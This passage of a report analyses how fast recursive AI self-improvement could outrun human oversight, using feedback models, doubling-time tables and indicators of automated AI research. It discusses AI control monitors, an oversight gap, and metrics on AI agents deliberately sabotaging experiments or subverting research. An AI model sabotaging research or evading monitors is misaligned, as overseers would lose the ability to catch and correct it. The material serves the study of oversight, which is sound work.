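3. **Increasing difficulty (σ)** is how quickly further progress gets harder. With σ = 2, the same rise in x lowers productivity by 18%. Together with the gain, this leaves it about 5% below where it started.
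4. **Feedback delay (τ)** is the time before the gain returns as more productive research.

The recursive reproduction number compares the gain that survives with the increase in difficulty:

R = χa/σ

In the example, R is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the extra progress fades over successive rounds. If the laboratory streamlined its reviews so that 80% of the gain survived, R would be 1.2 and the extra progress would grow, even with humans still doing the reviews. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress but, in the basic model, doesn't change R.

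When R is below 1, an outbreak dies out. In AI, the boost from each improvement fades, but progress continues because people keep doing research.

Burtsev simulates four scenarios that differ only in recursive gain. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit of the current research approach, and superintelligence at 80%. The feedback delay is six months. R rises at first because the surviving share, which starts at half, grows as AI improves. R later falls because progress gets harder near the limit. The peak values of R below follow from his equations.

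| Scenario | Recursive gain (a) | Peak R | Years to AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 years |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 years |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 years |

Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the other values to produce different kinds of behavior, since nobody has measured the gain, the surviving share or the difficulty. The resulting dates are therefore not forecasts, and the pattern across the four scenarios is more informative. The time to AGI varies about fivefold, but the time from AGI to superintelligence varies more than a hundredfold. Overseers could therefore infer rather little from the arrival date of AGI about how long they had left before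 superintelligence.

### Why crossing the threshold may not show

In the transient takeoff scenario, R starts at 1.5. An outbreak with that R and a generation time of six months would double about every ten months. In Burtsev's model, however, a small lead over the expected trend initially grows by only about 4% a year and takes about 18 years to double.

The reason is that the effect of R depends on how much research gets done. Close to the threshold, a deviation from the trend grows at a rate of approximately

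vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ),

where v is the current speed of progress. At R = 1 this is zero, and just above 1 it is barely positive, so the growth rate doesn't jump when R crosses the threshold. If v is small as well, even a fairly high R makes little difference for years. An overseer who looks only at capability could see an ordinary trend while the process is already self-amplifying. Conversely, a big increase in spending could make progress look explosive while R stays below 1.

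As research speeds up, the deviation grows faster, but for a given R and delay its growth rate cannot exceed a limit:

growth rate → ln R / τ

This has the same form as the epidemic formula, with feedback delay in place of generation time. When research moves very fast, increasing difficulty quickly removes any part of a lead that feedback doesn't renew, so the lead is R times what it was one delay earlier. If R = 1.5, the shortest possible doubling time is about ten months with a six-month delay and less than two months with a one-month delay.

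This doubling time applies to a laboratory's lead in x, which is logarithmic, and not to capability itself. Suppose a laboratory's costs are a factor of 1.1 below the trend. When its lead in x doubles, the factor becomes 1.21, because doubling a logarithm squares the number. Further doublings give 1.46, 2.1, 4.6 and 21. The formula holds only for small deviations, so the last few numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a lead that is hard to notice for several doublings could become obvious within two or three more.

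Monitors who watch one company at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined R is 1.1, so together they would sustain growth that neither could sustain alone. In another of Burtsev's simulations, three research groups that are individually below the threshold share their advances freely and get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, faster than a more secretive group of laboratories that puts in more effort.

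### Generation time as a limit

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but a better model can help with research only after someone has designed, trained and tested it. Ord shows that this makes infinite growth much harder to get. Each generation of models adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The time per generation would have to shrink quickly toward zero. If generations took two years, one year, six months and so on, halving each time, they would all be over after four years, but if they took one year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

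Generation times probably can't shrink that far. An AI system may be able to improve the software around it in seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The quick software improvements are likely to run out if the training and the machines stay the same.

Suppose every trip doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capability becomes infinite after 24 months. Now suppose no trip can take less than a month. Capability grows 16-fold in the first 22.5 months and then doubles every month. The minimum generation time keeps capability finite, but if overseers have a total delay of six months, capability would still grow 64-fold at that rate before their action took effect. It could grow even faster if later trips also brought larger gains.

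Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over more of the work, settle at a fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. He warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth toward infinity, which depends on how the process behaves later. Overseers don't need to settle this question, because they have to respond to growth over the next several months, and the current growth rate and generation time are more useful for that. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training and for later reinforcement learning.

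### Bottlenecks in compute, experiments and data

All these models could overstate the feedback if AI research depends on something that more intelligence can't supply. Computing power for experiments is the most obvious candidate. Researchers test ideas by training AI models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How fast AI self-improvement could grow depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their economic model gave conflicting results, so the historical data doesn't settle the question.

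Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before an experiment runs, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

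This last answer applies only to ideas that work similarly at small and large scale, and many may not. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others in which efficiency in the main training phase improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas help only large models, software progress could slow when computing power stops growing. But perhaps researchers found such ideas because computing power was growing, and would have found different ones otherwise. A complete halt in hardware growth is also a severe test, because the stock of AI chips is still growing about 3.3-fold a year.

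Real-world data may be harder to replace. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often check an answer immediately, so AI can practice without waiting for anyone. But it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is worthwhile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI progress could therefore accelerate on tasks with checkable answers while remaining slow elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but note that it could spread if AI discovered a way to learn from much less data. Even a narrow acceleration would worry overseers, because much of AI research consists of coding and optimization.

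Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Companies currently choose long runs to get the best model for their money, but they could choose shorter ones if models became outdated faster. Training time would therefore probably delay an acceleration without preventing it, though Ord's minimum generation time would still apply.

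There is little sign so far that any of these bottlenecks has stopped progress. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper say in a note for METR that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any of them and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings at Anthropic as showing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication has several plausible interpretations.

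Even if those findings are right, a bottleneck that has little effect when research runs at twice its former speed could severely limit it at ten times. But at ten times the former speed, a decade of progress would already take only a year. Bottlenecks may well determine how far research accelerates, but they protect overseers only if they slow it early.

### What current measurements show

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR has each model attempt every task about eight times and measures how long people take to do the tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm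 of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours or can be relied on to finish a 27-hour job.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

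The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks and adjusts for their difficulty, so that models can be compared even when their results come from different benchmarks. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A doubling has no meaning on this scale because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

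Other measures used in the models have units of their own.

| Quantity | Recent growth | What a doubling means |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Models succeed half the time at tasks that take people twice as long |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold to 10-fold a year, doubling every 3.6 to 7.6 months | Developers need half the computing power to train an equally capable model |
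| Stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year, doubling every 7 months | Twice as much computing capacity |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | Nothing |

The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency or training compute, a steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to doubling their product about every four months. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, because the rating scale is logarithmic.

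A longer time horizon may also reflect a smaller change than it suggests. If a model has a 1% chance of ruining a task for each hour the task would take a human, its 50% horizon is about 69 hours. Halving that chance to 0.5% doubles the horizon to about 138 hours. A model that never made mistakes on METR's tasks would have an infinite horizon, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

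The result also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's margin of error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

Lewis (2026) concludes in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale, because no measure guarantees that one more unit always represents the same improvement. Without such a scale, he argues, people can't determine whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. This is a strong objection to statements about capability in general, but it has less force against statements about quantities with natural units, such as the cost of a fixed research task or the time a laboratory needs to achieve a given efficiency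 gain. Those quantities are also closer to what overseers need to know, since runaway growth is growth in the speed of research.

Neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures that speed directly, and either could grow steadily because of rising investment, even with R below 1. A doubling time that kept shrinking while staff and computing power grew no faster than before would be better evidence of feedback. The time horizon's doubling time did fall from seven months to 3.6, but staff and chips multiplied over the same years, and METR changed its set of tasks.

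## How much delay a given growth rate allows

To work out how long they have to respond, overseers need to know the doubling time and the margin, which is the number of doublings between the first detectable sign of runaway growth and the level at which intervention no longer works. If growth is steady, the time available is the margin multiplied by the doubling time, and a response that takes longer will come too late. If growth accelerates, they have less time. Estimates of the margin are mostly guesswork.

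### The delay condition

If D is now the doubling time in months and L the total delay, a monitored quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the response takes effect. If the margin is m doublings, intervention stops working once the quantity reaches 2^m times its starting level. (This m is unrelated to the gain per trip in the generation-time formula.) The response is in time if 2^(L/D) is less than 2^m, which means that

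L < mD.

With a margin of three doublings and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the total delay must be under 10.8 months. If the doubling time is one month, the delay must be under three months.

The condition is a rough calculation from a simple model, not an established result about AI. It assumes that growth is steady, that the first sign appears as soon as growth changes, and that the response stops growth completely. If the response only halves the growth rate, the remaining doublings take twice as long, but the margin still runs out. If the first sign takes longer to appear, only the delay after it counts against the margin.

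Health authorities who respond late to an outbreak can often still bring cases back down. Overseers of AI research who respond late may be unable to reverse the progress already made, because stopping the research leaves the existing models and methods in place.

The margin and the doubling time must refer to the same quantity. Someone who measures task length might count three doublings of 3.6 months each, while someone who measures a quantity that grows twice as fast would count six doublings of 1.8 months. Both get a deadline of 10.8 months. Combining the margin from one with the doubling time from the other gives a wrong deadline of either 5.4 or 21.6 months.

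The closest published parallel is Gan's (2026) *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development while one of them is six months ahead. If the other secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own program before its rival catches up. The time the rival needs to catch up corresponds to mD. In Gan's scenario, it is 12 months at the start of the pause, which is twice the original lead because the rival has less to copy as it closes the gap.

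Gan also treats detection as random, which makes the requirement stricter. If the average wait for a finding equals the time available, the chance of a finding in time is only 63%. For a 95% chance, the average wait has to be about a third of the time available. If the deadline is 10.8 months and the response takes six, 4.8 months remain for detection, so the average detection delay can be only about 1.6 months.

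Treaty partners can manage with a much lower chance of detection. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection within the 12 months is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. But deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to cheat, so overseers need a high chance of detecting an acceleration that nobody intended.

### Growth during the delay

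The table shows how many times larger the monitored quantity is when the response takes effect.

| Doubling time | 1-week delay | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 13-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 3.6 months | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 1 week | 2 | 20 | 8,000 | 10^17 |

The 3.6-month row uses the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report for the time horizon. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours when someone starts to worry about the growth. If the response takes effect a week later, the horizon is about 28 hours and the models are practically the same. After a month it is 33 hours, and after three months it is 48. After 13 months it is about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time human work, and a policy written for models that can do a few days' work may no longer be suitable.

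The 13-month delay comes from a real case. On November 5, 2026, METR published its finding of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, measured, according to Mowshowitz's summary, against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. An outside evaluator therefore publicly confirmed the change about 13 months after it happened. This delay covers only detection, and any response would come later.

The largest number in the table, growth by a factor of 10^17 in 13 months, means that growth would reach some physical or practical limit long before anyone responded. It isn't a prediction, since nothing in AI research could grow that much in that time.

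### When each doubling is faster than the last

Runaway growth would probably not keep a constant doubling time. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction f of the time of the one before. Then m doublings take

D + Df + Df² + … + Df^(m−1) = D(1 − f^m) / (1 − f).

This replaces mD in the delay condition. As m increases, f^m shrinks toward zero, so all the doublings together take only

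D / (1 − f).

A longer delay is too late whatever the margin.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once machines did the research that makes computers cheaper. In the simplified version in Toby Ord's Forethought paper, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the machine researchers. The doublings therefore take two years, one year, half a year and so on (D is two years and f is one half), and the whole infinite series takes four years. An overseer who assumed a constant pace would expect a margin of ten doublings to last 20 years, but it would run out about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year.

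Solomonoff's own equations also include money. Human researchers alone halve the cost of computing every four years, and spending on machines adds artificial researchers to the human ones. If a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. In the middle case, the combined community doubles after about 5.3 years, then after another 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7, with each doubling again taking about half as long as the last. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought growth of at least 100-fold in the middle case's 11 years very likely. Most of that growth would come at the end, since the community is only about four times its original size after eight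 years.

A milder acceleration also changes the deadline considerably. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and f = 0.8, successive doublings take 3.6, 2.9, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.5 months. This value of f is illustrative, not an estimate, and corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3 in the growth equation.

| Margin in doublings | Time allowed at a constant pace (months) | Time allowed with f = 0.8 (months) |
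|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 18 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 36 | 16.1 |
| 20 | 72 | 17.8 |
| Any number | No limit | 18 |

The acceleration makes little difference when the margin is small, but it removes most of the time a large margin would otherwise provide. Increasing the margin from ten doublings to 20 adds three years at a constant pace but less than two months with the acceleration. An overseer with a total delay of 13 months would face more than 50-fold growth, instead of the 12-fold growth in the earlier table.

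A response time that is adequate at first can also become too slow. A three-month delay that starts with the first doubling lets the quantity grow 1.8-fold. If the same delay starts a year later, after five doublings, the quantity grows about ninefold. Gan finds a similar problem with pauses. Computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so the time the rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and to 5.7 after two. A rule that inspectors must find violations within a year would be adequate at the start of the pause. But if a secret program began at month 12, inspectors could take ten months to find it and still meet their deadline, and by then the rival would be ahead.

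Acceleration hurts overseers because most of the delay L does not get shorter as the doubling time D does, so L/D rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, which leaves 31 hours for the Cuban Missile Crisis. The compression matters because people would not also think and negotiate ten times faster. A better comparison, according to the paper, is a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help considerably, but decisions would still depend partly on the pace of human thought and institutions.

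The 18-month limit is less certain than it looks, partly because nobody can measure f precisely. The first two doublings would take 6.5 months at f = 0.8 and 6.8 months at f = 0.9. That difference of about 11 days is much too small to detect with current measures, yet all the doublings together would take 18 months at f = 0.8 and 36 months at f = 0.9. Ord warns that feedback processes near such borderlines are extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

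The acceleration also has to stop at some point. If a minimum generation time means that every doubling takes at least a month, a margin of 20 doublings lasts about 27 months, and there is no longer a date after which every response is too late. The minimum doesn't affect margins of up to six doublings, because the first six each take more than a month without it.

### Why the margin is uncertain

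Nobody knows the level of capability at which intervention fails, and it probably depends on the intervention. A company may be able to stop its own training run at a very high level. Stopping every company's training may become impossible much earlier, once several companies have the same methods. Safeguards that rely on people understanding what the models do might fail at another level. Each of these interventions has its own margin, and nobody has observed any of the failures.

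Even a fully specified model requires a choice about what counts as too late. Gan counts the pause as lost once the rival overtakes the leader. But in the same scenario, a leader that waits the full 36 months before restarting still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If losing meant reaching the final milestone second, the secret program would never have been decisive, and the leader's margin would have been unlimited.

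The starting point of the margin is also in dispute. METR thinks Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the early warning threshold, so some of the margin may be gone before the parties agree that the threshold has been crossed.

The way a company defines a threshold can also use up margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" level of self-improvement, which can be met in two ways. One criterion is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. If "several" means three months, AI will have advanced about three generations before anyone can confirm that it meets this criterion. The other criterion is a superhuman research agent, which might give an earlier warning.

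Doubling times are easier to estimate than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the current pace, whereas a 10% error in the doubling time changes the 10.8-month deadline by only about one month. The doubling time could still be biased if more skilled people set the human times for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

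### What overseers can conclude without knowing the margin

Overseers who don't know the margin can still work out how large it would have to be. If the total delay is L and the doubling time is D, the margin must be more than L/D doublings. For a delay of 13 months, that is 1.1 doublings if the doubling time is a year, 3.6 if it is 3.6 months, 13 if it is a month and 56 if it is a week.

When growth is very fast, whether a delay is acceptable hardly depends on which estimate of the margin is right. If the time horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every month, 13 doublings would take it to about 220,000 hours, or 110 years of full-time work. A 13-month delay would be acceptable only if people could still intervene successfully against models that completed century-long projects half the time. With weekly doubling, that assumption would be absurd. With yearly doubling, the time horizon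 would only slightly more than double during the delay, though even that is too much if the margin is very small.

At the measured doubling time of 3.6 months, a 13-month delay would be short enough if the margin were five doublings and far too long if it were two. There is no good evidence for either margin, so nobody can say whether such a delay is acceptable at this growth rate. Any specific deadline, such as the 10.8 months given by a margin of three doublings, is no more reliable than the margin used to calculate it.

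If growth is steady, halving the doubling time halves the delay allowed, whatever the margin. An overseer who was barely fast enough when task length doubled every seven months would be too slow if it doubled every 3.6 months.

### When one development cycle crosses the whole margin

These calculations treat growth as continuous, but outsiders usually see capability rise in steps, one for each new model. If a step is larger than the margin, the first model that shows the acceleration may already be past the level at which intervention works. If it is, the time available is zero, and testing every finished model on the day it appears would be no better than testing it a month later.

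An average doubling time can hide this problem. Suppose two laboratories both double some capability every 3.6 months on average. The first finishes a new model every 3.6 months, so each model is one doubling ahead of the last. The second finishes one every 18 months, so each is five doublings ahead. If the margin is three doublings, the first laboratory produces two models that overseers can study before it reaches the limit. The second goes directly from a model that seems safe to one that is two doublings past the limit.

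Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from about five hours to about 12, or about 1.3 doublings in a single release. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test the new model and the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the earlier five-hour estimate is correct, the increase was between almost zero and 3.7 doublings, so evaluators could not have ruled out that one release had crossed a margin of three doublings.

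A new method can bring a sudden jump in performance as well as faster growth. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, coincided with a one-off rise in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. The rise would have immediately used up part of any safety margin, and the steeper trend would have used up the remainder faster. Overseers who extrapolated from earlier models would not have expected either change.

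Much larger jumps are possible in theory. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the half-year an improvement takes to lead to better research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility of a leap from human-level to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or days, which could make every existing safety measure obsolete. Neither is evidence that such a jump is likely, and Cotra's best estimate for an actual release is little more than one doubling. But slow growth between past models doesn't rule out a large jump to the next one.

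More frequent monitoring helps only if something measurable changes between one model and the next. Developers can test a model partway through training or track how much work AI is doing inside the laboratory, and either might show several small increases in capability instead of one large jump. But if the dangerous ability appears only near the end of training, even these measurements will come too late.

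*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess and respond to them, and notes that the size of the changes also matters. Safeguards may still work when a response takes longer than the interval, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or developers can postpone deployment until a response is ready. These precautions can work even against a jump across the whole margin, because they apply before anyone uses the new model. They don't help if the danger begins during training, or if the company starts using the model in its own research before anyone has tested it.

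## Indicators of automated AI research and how late each one is

Much of the delay in detecting a speed-up in AI research depends on which indicator overseers watch. Some indicators change within days of a speed-up, others only after a whole model generation. Long before an AI company finishes its next model, its researchers may hand more work to the current one, run more experiments and find improvements sooner, all of which overseers could measure.

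### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event that people want warning of, and a lagging indicator changes after it. In an outbreak, confirmed cases lag behind infections because patients must first fall ill, see a doctor, take a test and wait for the result. Health agencies therefore look for earlier signals. In sentinel surveillance, selected clinics regularly report all their patients with, for example, flu-like symptoms, so officials can see a rise before laboratories confirm the cause. In wastewater surveillance, laboratories measure traces of a virus in sewage. People can shed virus before they feel ill, and they do so whether or not they get tested, so the amount in sewage may rise days before confirmed cases do. These signals are less specific than a confirmed case. Another virus may be causing the symptoms, and officials can't tell from a sewage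 sample exactly how many people are infected.

The nearest equivalent of a confirmed case in AI research is a finished model that scores higher on tests. Daily work leaves earlier traces, much as sewage can show an infection spreading before cases are confirmed. During 2026, OpenAI noticed that its researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels and that one team had stopped holding office hours, apparently because people were asking coding agents instead. This signal doesn't depend on anyone reporting automation, but it isn't specific, since requests would also fall if the infrastructure became more reliable. Outside evaluators who work within a few companies could serve as the equivalent of sentinel clinics. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff.

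Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which event it is compared with. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and treats one of them, AI's scores on research tasks, as a leading indicator, because a model must be able to do the work before it can take it over. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls the same scores lagging. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a high score comes before people use the model widely but after the research that produced it. If AI sped up that research, one cycle of self-improvement has already happened by the time the score is measured.

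The table covers one cycle of the loop, from a new model's first tests to the release of its successor. The last column counts from the day the new model starts to speed up research. The times are rough estimates for a company that keeps good records.

| Indicator | Who can see it directly | How often they could read it | Earliest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | The company, and outsiders with access | For every model, or during training | Before the speed-up, if testing comes before internal use |
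| Computing power spent on AI labor | The company | Daily | Days |
| AI's share of code and experiments | The company | Daily or weekly | Days to weeks |
| Researchers' use of time | The company | Weekly | Weeks |
| Staff estimates of speed-up | The company | Monthly | Weeks to months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | The company, and outsiders roughly | Every few months | Months |
| Time between model generations | The company; outsiders see only releases | Once per generation | One generation |
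| Capability indices | Anyone, after release | At every release | One generation, plus the wait for release |

Outsiders usually wait longer than a company's staff to see these indicators. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published figures for how it divided its computing power during the week of July 13 to 20, more than eight weeks earlier. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results on December 2, when it already had a stronger model. An indicator that staff can read within days may therefore be a lagging one for a regulator. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they recommend following several leading indicators in real time.

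### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues sort their metrics into four kinds by collection method. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from records of daily work, and organizational metrics from a company's staffing, spending and rules. They also judge how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

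| Kind | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experimental | Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | How often oversight systems catch deliberate sabotage by an AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate |
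| Experimental | Gains in computing efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI subverts real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
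| Organizational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Division of computing power among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Organizational | Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organizational | List of what AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Companies already publish a lot about test scores and staff opinions, which are easy to collect and reveal little to competitors. Data on how companies divide their computing power is also fairly easy to collect, since they track it for planning, but competitors could learn a lot from it.

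About half of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They use "oversight" to mean that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's work for errors. A company's capacity for oversight can differ from the oversight it carries out, because a company with enough skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money.

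Suppose AI agents submit 1,000 code changes a week, 300 of which need careful human review, and staff review 240, leaving a gap of 60. If a new model doubles the output and nothing else changes, 600 changes need review and the gap rises to 360. But if the new model makes fewer mistakes, so that only 15% of its changes need review, the gap stays at 60. Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It may free researchers to do more checking, and agents leave detailed logs that people can inspect. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it.

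The most direct measure of the gap is the share of AI-generated work found to have defects, along with how long people take to discover them, which is itself a detection delay. A company that takes three weeks to find ordinary bugs in its agents' code will probably not notice subtler problems any sooner. Chan and colleagues also recommend reading metrics together. More defects would be especially worrying if AI were also playing a growing part in high-stakes decisions.

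According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' actions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. A company could find out which by telling an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of its research environment and counting how often the monitor catches it.

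Chan and colleagues want companies to collect most of the data. They suggest that companies start with test scores and staff surveys, to see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. For oversight, companies could start with AI's part in major decisions, researchers' use of time and the list of permissions. Governments would set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and ask about high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and spending. Nonprofits and other outsiders would estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

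Sarma and colleagues agree that companies are best placed to measure automation, but point out that none has much reason to report first. A company that reports alone may help its competitors or attract regulation. They suggest industry-wide commitments or agreements arranged with government help.

None of the 14 metrics has a threshold for action. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds for its own figures. They instead propose an audit in which researchers must explain their work to independent examiners without help from AI, and stop developing it if they can't. This would set a clear threshold for human understanding, but not for the speed of research, which could accelerate dangerously even if a team understood its work perfectly. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading company.

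### Tests of AI on research tasks

Tests can give the earliest warning because a company can run them before its researchers start using a model. Outsiders often have to wait for the public release, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Tests existed for the lower two rungs, but the workshop's participants knew of none for the upper two. Full automation requires all four, so evidence about the top of the ladder may arrive only shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to master each rung. If each takes less time than the one before, overseers should expect the next to take less time still.

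Anthropic has since tried to test something close to the upper rungs. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Because the company chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and the change over time is more informative than the scores themselves.

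Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often become saturated within two years, meaning that models score close to full marks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, scores rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, they rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in 15 months. A saturated test cannot reveal an acceleration, because a model that is slightly better than its predecessor and one that is vastly better both score close to 100%. Overseers then have to wait for a harder test, and its results may not be comparable with the old ones.

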